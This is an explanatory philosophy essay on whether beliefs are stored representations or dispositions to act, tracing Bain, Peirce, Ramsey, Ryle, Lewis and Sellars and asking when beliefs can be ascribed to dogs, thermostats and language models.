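# Whether beliefs are stored states or capacities for action, and when to ascribe them to animals and machines

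## What it means to believe something, and the main answers

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. Suppose Nora learned from a timetable this morning that the last train home leaves at 11:40. At nine in the evening, she is at dinner with friends, discussing a film and not thinking about trains. She still believes that the last train leaves at 11:40. Philosophers disagree about what it is about Nora at nine o'clock that makes it true that she believes this.

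In everyday English, "I believe" often signals doubt, or else a creed. The philosophical use implies neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes among its examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Almost all of a person's beliefs are out of mind at any given moment. A belief that someone has even while not thinking of it is called standing, and one they are thinking of now is called occurrent. Nora's belief about the train was occurrent when she read the timetable, is standing now, and will be occurrent again when she looks at her watch.

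Nora believes that the last train leaves at 11:40. What she believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses: "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences but express the same proposition. Belief is one of several attitudes that people take towards propositions, known as "propositional attitudes". Hope is another, and Nora's host, who would like her to stay, may hope that the train does not leave at 11:40. Belief differs from hope because the standard of correctness for a belief is truth. *Are language models rational?* (2024) holds that a belief that is not true is defective for that reason. The host's hope is not defective merely because the train leaves on time. To ascribe a belief to a person, an animal or a machine is to say that it believes something, and much of the dispute is about when such ascriptions are true.

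A disposition is a readiness to do or undergo something if certain conditions arise. Salt in a dry jar is disposed to dissolve in water, and a woman who is fast asleep may still be someone who runs a six-minute mile. Standing beliefs resemble these cases, since Nora's belief persists even when nothing she is doing or thinking involves trains. This resemblance does not settle what belief is, because a stored item, such as a note in a drawer, also persists when no one is using it. Someone who thinks of beliefs as stored items can agree that Nora is disposed to retrieve hers. The two sides disagree about whether the disposition is the belief itself or only a consequence of it.

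### Four answers

The most popular answer, representationalism, is that Nora has something stored in her mind. A representation is an internal state that stands for how things are and can be correct or mistaken. On this view, Nora has had one since the morning with the content that the last train leaves at 11:40. If the railway has changed the timetable, the representation is still there but is now false. A person might also store the content of a daydream, so a belief must be ready for use in a characteristic way, in drawing conclusions and working out how to get what she wants. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that the representation must be in her "belief box". Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, took the stored items to be sentences in an inner language of thought.

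This view fits the way people talk about memory and makes it easy to see how a belief could cause an action. But it has trouble explaining how a person can have so many beliefs. Nora presumably also believes that the last train leaves before midnight, before one minute past midnight, and so on without end, and nobody wants to say that she has stored each of these beliefs separately. The usual reply is that she has stored one and believes the rest only implicitly, meaning that she could quickly derive them. This is reasonable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between what Nora implicitly believes and what she could merely work out if she tried.

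Dispositionalists hold that to believe the last train leaves at 11:40 is to be disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. If someone asked Nora about trains, she would answer "11:40". She will fetch her coat at about a quarter past eleven, and she would be surprised to find the platform dark at half past. If the host proposed a midnight walk, she would conclude that she could not join it and still get home. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a compact version of this view from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his version, Nora believes the train leaves at 11:40 if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires in a world where the train does leave at 11:40 and her other beliefs are true.

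The mention of desires matters because, if Nora secretly wanted to be stranded, she would believe the same thing about the train and stay in her chair. No particular behaviour always accompanies the belief, so anyone who tries to define belief by outward behaviour alone will find that the definition has to mention other beliefs and desires. Roderick Chisholm pressed this objection in 1957. Most later dispositionalists have given up defining belief by behaviour alone and let the definition mention other mental states. Many also add dispositions to feel and to think, such as a disposition to feel surprise as well as to show it.

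Dispositionalists still hold that the inner machinery is incidental to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, a visitor from space who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan and behaves in every respect as a human being would. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes that tax returns are due on April 15, even though we have no idea what is inside his head. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) reports that dispositionalists like to compare beliefs to personality traits, since a person can be extraverted without any single thing inside her being her extraversion.

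Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but they focus on making sense of it as a whole. Suppose an observer who knows nothing of the timetable watches Nora all evening. She refuses a second coffee at ten past eleven, says her goodbyes, and walks quickly towards the station. If the observer credits her with a belief about the 11:40 train and a wish to sleep at home, her actions form a pattern that would be very hard to see in a description of her muscles and nerves. Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, held that having beliefs is just having behaviour with patterns of this sort. Donald Davidson held a related view, built around the task of interpreting a stranger's language. Both accepted that if two incompatible interpretations fit everything a person does and would do equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. A representationalist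 can reply that one of the two contents is stored and the other is not, whether or not any observer could tell.

The remaining answer explains belief by what a believer can be held to. If Nora tells a friend that the last train leaves at 11:40, he may rely on her word and complain if the train turns out to have left at 11:20. He may ask how she knows, and she can cite the timetable. She cannot consistently go on to tell him that he has until midnight to catch it. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to give an empirical description of it. Robert Brandom later extended this idea about knowledge into a general account of claims and beliefs, in which a believer has taken on a commitment and may have to show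 that she is entitled to it. On this view, Nora's belief at nine o'clock is somewhat like a debt, in that she has it even while thinking of something else, and inspecting her brain alone would not reveal it.

These answers overlap and do not cover every view. Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects, is compatible both with beliefs being stored representations and with their being patterns that an interpreter finds. Eliminativists, such as Paul Churchland, think that a mature science of the brain will have no use for beliefs, much as chemistry has none for phlogiston.

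### Belief, knowledge and skill

Nora may believe that the train leaves at 11:40 without knowing that it does. If the railway has rescheduled the train for an earlier time, her belief is false and was never knowledge, however carefully she read the timetable. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier criticised this analysis in 1963, and most later accounts amend it while still treating knowledge as a kind of belief.

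Knowing that something is so also seems to differ from knowing how to do something. Nora knows that the train leaves at 11:40, and she knows how to ride a bicycle to the station. Her knowledge of how to ride may not consist of any beliefs, unless cyclists have many beliefs about small adjustments of balance that they could never state. Gilbert Ryle emphasized this contrast in 1949, but others have since argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

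### Dogs, thermostats and language models

Nora has a memory of the timetable and is disposed to leave in time. An observer can make sense of her evening, and she can answer for what she says. All four theories therefore count her as a believer, so her case doesn't help us decide which of these features is the belief and which merely accompany it. Deciding that requires cases in which some of the features are present and others are missing, and animals and machines provide them.

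A dog trots to the station every evening to meet its owner's train. Most dispositionalists will say the dog believes its owner is coming, since it is disposed to act as though she were. Representationalists will want to know what goes on inside the dog, but their view does not require the representation to be in a public language such as English. Dennett's interpreter would find it useful to ascribe the belief. Davidson, also an interpretationist, denied that dogs have beliefs, because he thought an interpreter must work out a creature's beliefs and the meanings of its words together, and dogs have no words. Sellars' and Brandom's accounts also tie belief closely to language, and leave little room for a believer that cannot give or ask for reasons.

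A thermostat is a harder case than a dog for theories that ascribe beliefs generously. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. He was prepared to allow even a thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Interpretationists need not agree that a thermostat has beliefs. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett's defence is that an interpretable system has beliefs only if ascribing them explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and a thermostat is easy to explain as an artefact.

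On a relaxed reading, even an old thermostat meets the conditions philosophers commonly set for representation. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives three: a representation must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must have a function that makes error possible. The thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, its bending switches the heating on, and if someone puts a lamp beneath it, the strip responds as though the whole room were warm. Representationalists who deny that thermostats have beliefs must therefore require more than representation, and they do. Fred Dretske, for example, discussed marine bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down to water low in oxygen. He granted that the magnets represent a direction but denied that the bacteria have beliefs, for which he required many such systems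 working together and shaped in part by learning. He regarded how many, and how well integrated, as largely a question of terminology. Sellars excludes the thermostat for a different kind of reason. On his view, a reliable response to temperature or colour expresses knowledge only if whoever makes it also knows that such responses are reliable, and a thermostat lacks that knowledge.

Language models raise the same questions in a less tidy form. A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. Developers train it on text, often trillions of words, cut into "tokens" (words or pieces of words). For each stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token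 more probable. The weights remain after training. When a user later types "The last train leaves at", the network converts the tokens into lists of numbers and transforms these from layer to layer. These passing numbers are called activations, and they depend on the particular input. The network then produces a new set of probabilities, from which the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and begins again. A model with only this training continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good conversation and on people's rankings of its answers. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

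Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model merely predicts words and so cannot believe anything. The inference ignores the model's later training and mistakes the task that shaped the model for a full description of what it does. *Are language models rational?* sets out a quick argument for the opposite conclusion: models can tell us the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so they have beliefs. But anyone who doubts that models have beliefs will doubt for the same reason that they know things, and the argument gives such a person no independent reason to accept that being able to name the capital amounts to knowing it.

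Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theories one at a time. Their main subject is the "language agent", a program that combines a language model with files where it records observations and plans in English. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their replies in its plans. The agent had the dispositions of someone who wanted a party, and an interpreter would find its behavior hard to explain otherwise. Its files also held sentences that could be true or false and that directly shaped what it did, which meets much of Fodor's standard for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on most leading theories language agents can have beliefs. They acknowledge that philosophers who count dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief may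 disagree. On Eric Schwitzgebel's version of that view, an agent without experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

The representationalist part of this argument is the least secure. A notebook also contains sentences that are true or false, and they shape what Nora does if she consults it, yet the notebook believes nothing. The argument therefore depends on whether the sentences in the file have meaning for the system that processes them, and so on the language model at its centre. The model itself contains no file of sentences to read. A representationalist might look for something like standing beliefs in its weights and something like occurrent ones in its activations, but would have to show that the model uses those states as information about the world. Another worry is that a model may give conflicting answers when a user rephrases a question. If a person did that about the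 last train, her friends would be unsure what she believed, or whether she had a view at all.

The answer matters beyond the theory of mind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that notions such as deception and intention depend on that of belief, yet no theory of belief is generally accepted. Experiments are of limited help. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether ascribing an underlying state of belief to models makes their various outputs predictable. It found that this can be a useful abstraction, but conceded that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A representationalist can take that position and ask what the model has stored and how it uses it. Dennett could hardly have taken it, at least where no simpler description of the model predicts its behaviour as well.

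## Belief as readiness to act, from Bain to Ryle (1859–1972)

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain discussed belief at the end of his long account of the will in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), rather than with the intellect, because he held that belief is "essentially related to the active part of our being". According to *Introduction to Ethical Studies*, an open-source reader, he called it "a preparation to act". On this view, what matters about Nora is her readiness to leave in time for the 11:40.

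The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), turned the same thought into a test for telling beliefs apart. He thought that to make an idea clear one should look at the conduct it leads to, whereas logic textbooks of his time defined a clear idea as one that a person recognises wherever he meets it and does not mistake for any other. He held that to believe something is to have acquired a habit, or rule of action. Two beliefs that produce the same habits are therefore one belief, even if they feel different to the person who has them, just as a tune played in another key is still the same tune. Peirce later wrote that pragmatism, the philosophy he founded, was hardly more than a corollary of Bain's definition.

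A habit persists while nobody is exercising it, so Peirce's account can explain how Nora still holds a belief while discussing a film. It is less helpful for explaining how confident she is, because she would walk to the station whether she was certain of the 11:40 or merely thought it likely.

### Measuring belief at a crossroads

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge, proposed to measure the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it. He argued against measuring it by the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of.

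In Ramsey's example, a traveller comes to a crossroads and takes the road he thinks is probably right. He then sees a man across the fields who could tell him the way. Walking over to ask would take time and effort, and the surer the traveller is of his road, the shorter the detour he will make to check. Ramsey measured the traveller's confidence by the longest detour he would be willing to make, a distance d.

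Let r be the value to him of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking the distance d to ask, all in the same units. Let p be his degree of belief that he is on the right road. If he presses on without asking, the value he can expect is

pr + (1 − p)w.

If he asks, he will certainly arrive at the right place, but he will have paid for the detour, so the value is

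r − f(d).

At the distance d he is indifferent between asking and pressing on, so the two values are equal:

r − f(d) = pr + (1 − p)w.

Rearranging gives f(d) = (1 − p)(r − w), and therefore

p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

The middle step means that the most he will give up to ask is what he would lose by going wrong, multiplied by the probability he assigns to going wrong.

Suppose he values reaching the right place at 100 and the wrong one at 20, and the longest detour he would make to ask the way loses him 16. Then his degree of belief that he is on the right road is p = 1 − 16/80 = 0.8. Asking is worth 100 − 16 = 84 to him, the same as pressing on, which is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. If he would accept a loss of only 4, his degree of belief would be 0.95. If he would accept a loss of 40, it would be 0.5, and with two roads to choose from he would have no idea which was right.

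One cannot infer anything about his belief from the distance alone. A man with a bad leg will make a shorter detour than an equally confident healthy man, and a man who will lose his job if he ends up in the wrong town will make a longer one. To use the formula, one must know what the traveller wants and how much, and wants are no easier to observe than beliefs.

Ramsey saw this, and in the same essay described how to work out both from a person's choices. He began with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a dinner, but does not mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the dinner on tails or the other way round. Then she believes to degree one half that the coin will land heads. If she would be equally content with either bet or a bicycle for certain, the bicycle's value is halfway between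 those of the dinner and the holiday. More comparisons like this yield a scale of values, which one can use to measure her belief in other propositions. If she is indifferent between something worth *a* for certain and a bet worth *b* if a proposition is true and *c* if it is false, her degree of belief in it is (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). The traveller is a special case, with *a* = *r* − *f*(*d*), *b* = *r* and *c* = *w*.

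The method assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected value given their own beliefs and desires, which is at best roughly true. Ramsey soon changed his interpretation of the numbers. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his psychological reading with one on which they express a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, it is less clear that the figure of 0.8 measures anything in the traveller.

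He was also cautious about animals. According to *The Next Swan*, a LessWrong essay on Ramsey, he distinguished beliefs that someone consciously holds and expresses in words or images from habits of response, such as an animal's avoidance of food it has learned is harmful. Yet the arithmetic does not depend on words. A dog that runs back along a trail to sniff again before choosing a fork also spends time and effort to check.

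### Ryle and the thin ice

After Ramsey died in 1930, Richard Braithwaite prepared his papers for publication and soon set out his own dispositional account of belief. He held that to believe a proposition is to entertain it and to be disposed to act as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Braithwaite's emphasis was on something like occurrent belief. At nine o'clock Nora is not entertaining any proposition about trains, so only the disposition can be her belief then.

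Gilbert Ryle gave the dispositional view its best-known form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes and nicknamed the Ghost in the Machine. In that picture, each person has a body that anyone can observe and a mind that only its owner can observe, and a word like "believe" refers to episodes in the owner's private history. Ryle objected that no teacher or friend could then ever be sure that a comment about someone else's mind was true. Yet people make such comments all the time, and correct them when they are wrong.

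Ryle blamed the picture on what he called a category mistake. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the University is, as though it were another institution alongside them. The University is the way everything he has seen is organised. On Ryle's view, someone who knows how Nora acts, talks and reacts, and still wants to know where her believing is, has made the same mistake. Few philosophers would ask the question so bluntly, but Daniel Dennett argued in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* (2002) that Ryle was targeting errors people hold without quite noticing. Few manage to escape these errors, though everyone can laugh at them once someone points them out.

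Ryle held that "believe" stands for a readiness to do many different sorts of things, with no separate act of believing behind them. Grammar encourages the mistake of looking for such an act, because some words for dispositions have a matching word for an activity. A cigarette smoker, for example, is someone who from time to time smokes cigarettes. Ryle thought "believe" was more like "solicitor". A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures, and it would be silly to conclude that his real professional activity is a hidden one called "solicitoring".

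Ryle's best example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He skates warily and warns other skaters. He agrees when someone says the ice is thin, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from its being thin. He also shudders and keeps imagining possible disasters. A shudder and an inference have little in common as events, but Ryle connects them because describing either one requires the phrase "thin ice".

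Ryle held that "know" stands for a capacity to get things right, while "believe" stands for a tendency, which can be obstinate, wavering or childlike. He drew this distinction even though a man who knows that the ice is thin, and cares about it, will behave in much the same way as a man who believes it. The distinction explains why people ask how someone knows a thing but why he believes it, just as they ask how someone ties a clove hitch but why he always ties granny knots.

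According to *The Concept of Mind*, someone who says that the skater believes the ice is thin is offering an "inference-ticket", which entitles her listeners to predict what the skater will do, explain what he has done, and try to change what he does. She is not reporting an event, hidden or otherwise. Ryle rejected the idea that something inside the skater must make the ticket valid, as there must be rails for a train to run. He argued that we would infer this inner something only from the success of our predictions, so it cannot be what entitles us to make them. If the first inference needed such support, the inference to that support would need further support, and so on without end.

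This is a good argument about what entitles us to ascribe beliefs, but a weaker reason for not investigating what happens inside the believer. People knew that sugar was soluble long before chemists could explain why, and they didn't have to stop calling it soluble once the explanation came.

Ryle remarked that because dogs and infants can be taught, we are unsure whether to say that they have minds, whereas we readily grant a mind to a creature that can learn by following instructions. A dog could show part of the skater's pattern of behavior by keeping off the ice and whining when its owner stepped onto it, but it could not dispute a claim that the ice was safe.

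### Believers who do not act the part

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, many readers have taken Ryle for a philosophical behaviourist. Philosophical behaviourists hold that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. The skater's imaginings don't fit this view well, but critics directed their main objection at a theory of outward behaviour.

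In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both objected that a belief disposes someone to a particular action only in combination with her other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off the rain and wants to stay dry. In *Mental Acts*, Geach gave the example of Samuel Johnson, who once did penance in the market place at Uttoxeter. Johnson might have begun by standing there bareheaded, waiting for a shower that he saw coming, and only someone who knew that he wanted to do penance could have recognised from this that he expected rain. Geach complained that Ryle's example of a gardener who expects rain works only because the reader assumes that the gardener wants the garden to do well. Similarly, a skater who believes that the ice is thin may skate straight across it if she wants to drown or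 thinks the water is ankle-deep.

A dispositionalist can add these conditions to the definition, so that to believe it will rain is partly to be disposed to take an umbrella if one wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas help. This may be true, but it defines a belief in terms of a desire and another belief. Defining the desire by behaviour brings back the original belief, because people who want to stay dry take umbrellas only when they believe it will rain. The attempt to replace mental words with words for behaviour is therefore circular. Ramsey had faced the same difficulty in his crossroads example. He dealt with it by working out beliefs and values together, though only for people whose choices already fit his theory.

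Other believers hide their beliefs, cannot act on them, or never have reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the opinion to himself. A recently paralysed person still has beliefs about the rain. An American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice and never do anything that depends on it.

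The dispositionalist can reply that the paralysed person would fetch an umbrella if the paralysis healed, and that the Muscovite would speak up if the regime changed. It may be unreasonable to ask for an exact list of such conditions. Nancy Cartwright pointed out in 1983 that even respectable claims in physics often hold only if all else is equal. Ryle had similarly said that we do not deny that a man knows French just because he fails to respond to it when drunk, asleep or in a panic.

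That answer seems fair for paralysis, where something has interfered with a disposition, but it is less convincing for the Muscovite. He keeps quiet because he is acting sensibly on his other beliefs and desires, and he may take care to behave exactly like a man who approves of the purges. We also can't safely equate his present opinion with what he would say under a new regime, since the new regime might change his mind.

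### Admitting the inner life

Liberal dispositionalists, among them H. H. Price and later Eric Schwitzgebel, answer by counting private reactions as well as public ones. The Muscovite condemns the purges in silent speech and feels disapproval when he reads the newspaper, and these reactions count towards his belief as much as anything he might say aloud. Liberals accept that describing one belief may involve mentioning other beliefs and desires, because they have given up trying to define belief in non-mental terms. Ryle is arguably a liberal too, since his account of the skater's belief includes shuddering.

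Those who had hoped to reduce mind to behaviour lose a great deal if they accept this reply. They wanted to say what belief is in terms that already apply to bodies and their movements, but the liberal explains it through surprise, confidence, silent speech and desire, which need explaining as much as belief did. A physicalist, who holds that everything in the world is physical, can accept the liberal account, since a feeling of surprise may be a physical process. But the account doesn't help her show that the feeling is physical. This was a serious drawback, because defending physicalism was one of the main reasons philosophers took an interest in theories of belief from the 1960s to the 1980s.

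The reply also makes beliefs harder to ascribe to strangers. If belief includes a readiness to feel surprise as well as to show it, then the behaviour of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, no longer guarantees that he shares our beliefs about tax returns.

### Defining every mental state at once

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1972) showed how the definition of a belief could mention desires, and the definition of a desire could mention beliefs, without circularity. He began with a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and reconstructs a murder. X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, the detective says. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names and he does not define them, but everyone understands him because "X", "Y" and "Z" name whichever three people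 did what the story describes. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Lewis proposed to treat mental words in the same way. The story here consists of the platitudes of common-sense psychology, such as that when people in a certain combination of mental states receive a certain stimulus, they tend to enter certain other mental states and respond in certain ways. He included only those that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows.

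A theory with only two mental terms shows how the definition works. Let b be the belief that it will rain and d the desire to stay dry, and suppose the whole theory is that dark clouds tend to cause b, a recent chill tends to cause d, and b and d together tend to cause a person to take an umbrella. Replacing the mental terms with variables gives the claim that there is exactly one pair of states, x₁ and x₂, such that dark clouds tend to cause x₁, a recent chill tends to cause x₂, and x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause a person to take an umbrella. The belief is defined as the first member of that pair and the desire as the second. The definition of the belief still refers to the desire, but only as a state with certain causes and effects, so it contains no mental terms.

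For the full theory, let **t** stand for the whole list of mental terms and T[**t**] for the platitudes, joined into one long sentence. Putting variables in place of the mental terms gives T[**x**]. The statement that some list of states satisfies it,

∃**x** T[**x**],

is the theory's Ramsey sentence, which philosophers call after the same Ramsey who devised the crossroads measure. Lewis' definition adds that there is only one such list:

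**t** = ℩**x** T[**x**].

The symbol ℩**x** means "the **x** such that". In words, the mental states are the one list of states that are related to stimuli, behaviour and each other as the platitudes describe. The name of each mental state refers to whatever occupies its causal role. Chisholm and Geach were right that no behaviour follows from a belief alone, and the definition allows for this by giving roles to all the mental states together.

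There seem to be as many beliefs as there are propositions to believe, so a list of them would be very long. Lewis suggested treating belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. He also allowed for mistakes in the platitudes. If the detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, the listeners can still work out who Y is. Similarly, our inner states need to satisfy only most of the platitudes.

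This is explicit functionalism, and it differs from Ryle's view in two ways. First, the platitudes cover what typically produces a belief as well as what it leads to. Looking at a red shirt in good light, for example, typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Second, the occupant of the role is a real state that causes behaviour. Ryle had warned against looking for such rails, but Lewis expected physiologists to discover what the state is. If the belief that it will rain is by definition the occupant of a certain role, and a particular neural state turns out to occupy that role, then the belief is that neural state. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis described himself as an "ex-Rylean" who had kept some part of the Rylean legacy.

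Lewis noted that different states, neural or not, might occupy the same roles in different organisms. His definition therefore does not require a brain like ours, and Rudolfo would have beliefs if his inner states were related in the right way. A thermostat would qualify much less easily. The bending of its metal strip has a cause and an effect, but nothing else in it occupies the roles of desire, perception or pain, and the terms Lewis defines apply together or not at all. People would also have no beliefs if nothing in them came close to satisfying the platitudes, and Churchland and other eliminativists think this may be our situation.

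Lewis called the story that someone introduced the word "belief" as the detective introduces "X" a myth. He took it from Sellars, who had imagined ancestors able to speak only of outward things until a genius among them invented a theory of inner states. Lewis thought it a good myth if our words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He had not tested whether they do, but he offered as evidence that the platitudes sound true by definition and that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, as one would expect if the platitudes fix the meanings of mental words. This evidence is thin, because Ryle could have said that the platitudes sound true by definition because people learn them in learning to use the words, which explains the impression just as well without any hidden inner states.

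## Sellars on knowing and giving reasons (1951–1981)

The myth that Lewis borrowed comes near the end of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, three lectures that Wilfrid Sellars gave in London in March 1956, but most of the lectures are about how knowledge begins. Nora knows when the last train leaves because she read a timetable, and she trusts the timetable because earlier ones proved accurate. Her reasons must stop somewhere, and empiricists had usually held that they stop at what her senses give her. Sellars argued that the senses alone give no one knowledge, and he called the opposite view the Myth of the Given.

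### Three claims about sensing

Sellars began with the sense-datum theory, which was popular among philosophers of perception in the first half of the twentieth century. Suppose Nora sees a tomato. She could be wrong about its colour if the light is odd, or even about whether it is a tomato, since it could be wax. Many philosophers thought she could not be wrong about the bulgy red patch in her field of vision. They called the patch a sense datum and said she senses it. If sensing the patch is itself knowledge and needs no support from anything else she knows, it could serve as a foundation for the rest of her knowledge.

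In section 3, Sellars pointed out that what Nora senses is a thing, the patch, whereas what she knows is a fact, such as the fact that the patch is red. A sense-datum theorist can close this gap by saying that sensing a red patch includes knowing that it is red. In section 6, Sellars showed that the theorist is then in trouble, because he will want to hold all of the following:

- Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
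- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- People have to learn how to know facts of the form "this is red".

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If sensing includes knowing facts and nobody has to learn to sense, then people can know some facts without learning how. If sensing includes knowing facts and knowing facts takes learning, then sensing takes learning too. And if a newborn baby can sense but cannot yet know facts, then sensing does not include knowing facts.

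The theorist could say that people learn to sense, but nobody learns to have itches, tickles and afterimages, so sense data would then have little to do with these, which he took to be examples. He could say that some knowledge of facts is unlearned, but most empiricists think people learn to sort things into kinds. Or he could say that sensing is not knowledge. Sensing might still be necessary for seeing that a tomato is red, as having eyes is, but it could not be the foundation he was looking for.

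Sellars thought that the theory confused two ideas. One is that people and animals have sensations, which help to explain why a person can seem to see something red when nothing red is there. The other is that people know some facts without inferring them, and that these facts are the evidence for everything else they know. He accepted that there are sensations but denied that having one is a way of knowing something. In section 7 he suggested that people confuse the two ideas because it makes no sense to call a sensation mistaken, which makes sensations look like an exceptionally safe kind of knowledge. But it makes no sense to call a sensation correct either, so the fact that it cannot be mistaken does not make it knowledge.

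Sense data are only one version of the Given. In *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, Brandom says that every version posits a kind of awareness that people have before they have any concepts, and that can amount to knowledge or be evidence for it. An empiricist who gives up sense data can therefore still believe in the Given. He might say that Nora can be wrong about whether a tomato is red but not about whether it looks red to her, and that knowledge starts with how things look.

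### Learning to say how a tie looks

Sellars answered this proposal with a story, which starts in section 14. John works in a tie shop. He has learned the colour words in the usual way, except that he has never looked at anything in unusual light. Then electric lighting arrives, and John installs it in his shop. He offers his neighbour Jim a tie that he calls green. Jim takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, and Jim replies that this would be a strange kind of change. The next time someone asks about the tie indoors, John stifles the impulse to call it green and says that it is blue. He is inferring the colour from what happened last time, not reporting what he sees.

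Later John learns to say, "It looks green, but take it outside and see." In section 16, Sellars argued that when we say the tie looks green to John, we attribute to his experience the claim that the tie is green, but we do not endorse that claim. When we say he sees that the tie is green, we also endorse it. Sellars offered this explanation in place of the view that John has started to notice a new sort of fact, about appearances, which is safer to report than the colour of the tie.

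On this account, nobody can understand "looks green" without already understanding "is green", since the claim John holds back from making is that the tie is green. Knowledge of colours therefore cannot begin with the ability to say how things look. In sections 18 and 19, Sellars added that understanding "is green" takes more than responding to green things with the right word. A person must also know the conditions in which she can tell a thing's colour by looking, and for that she needs concepts of daylight, lamps, and objects that keep their colour when someone carries them through a door. He concluded that a person can have the concept of green only by having a whole battery of concepts to which it belongs.

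This account has the advantage of explaining how appearances can be vague. In Brandom's example, a figure can look many-sided to someone without looking as if it has any particular number of sides. If a many-sided patch were present to the viewer's mind, it would have a definite number of sides, such as 119, as any many-sided thing does. But a claim can be unspecific, as people's claims often are.

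Brandom also uses the account to explain why people seem unable to be wrong about how things look to them. When John says that the tie looks green, he does not commit himself to any claim about the tie's colour, so he cannot be wrong about it. Brandom holds that John's remark is not a report at all, which goes further than Sellars's text. In section 16, Sellars says that someone who makes such a remark is reporting that his experience is, as an experience, just like one of seeing that the thing is green. The argument against the Given holds on either reading, because John needs the concept of being green even to make the report.

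John's story shows only how talk about looks could have grown out of talk about colours, and Brandom agrees that Sellars did not try to prove that it had to happen this way. But the empiricist needed talk about looks to come first, and the story shows how we can understand such talk without supposing that it did.

### Thermometers and parrots

This leaves ordinary remarks such as "This is green", said by someone looking at a leaf in good light. She does not infer that the leaf is green, yet other people rightly take her word for it. In section 32, Sellars asked what gives her remark its authority. "Two plus two is four" is credible whoever says it and whenever they say it, but "This is green" is credible only when someone says it in the right circumstances.

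Sellars pointed out in section 33 that following a rule takes more than conforming to a regularity. Thunder regularly comes after lightning, for example, but it isn't following a rule. If the speaker is following a rule that allows people to say "This is green" when they are facing something green, she must take it that she is facing something green. She would therefore have to be aware of this before she used the word, and that awareness would be another instance of the Given.

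In section 35, Sellars considered a simpler view, which the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised as the "thermometer view". On this view, "This is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker has an acquired tendency to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. A thermometer has a similar tendency to show 20 degrees when the room is at 20 degrees. Brandom adds the example of a parrot taught to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a human observer. Brandom observes that even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in some and not in others.

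For Sellars, a report such as "This is green" expresses knowledge only if it is reliable, so that other people can infer from it that something green is there. The speaker must also recognise that it is reliable, which means knowing that her saying "This is green" in conditions like these is a good sign that something green is present. The parrot and the thermometer are reliable, and their owners can learn about colours and temperatures from them. But neither has any idea of signs, conditions, or its own reports, so neither can recognise that it is reliable.

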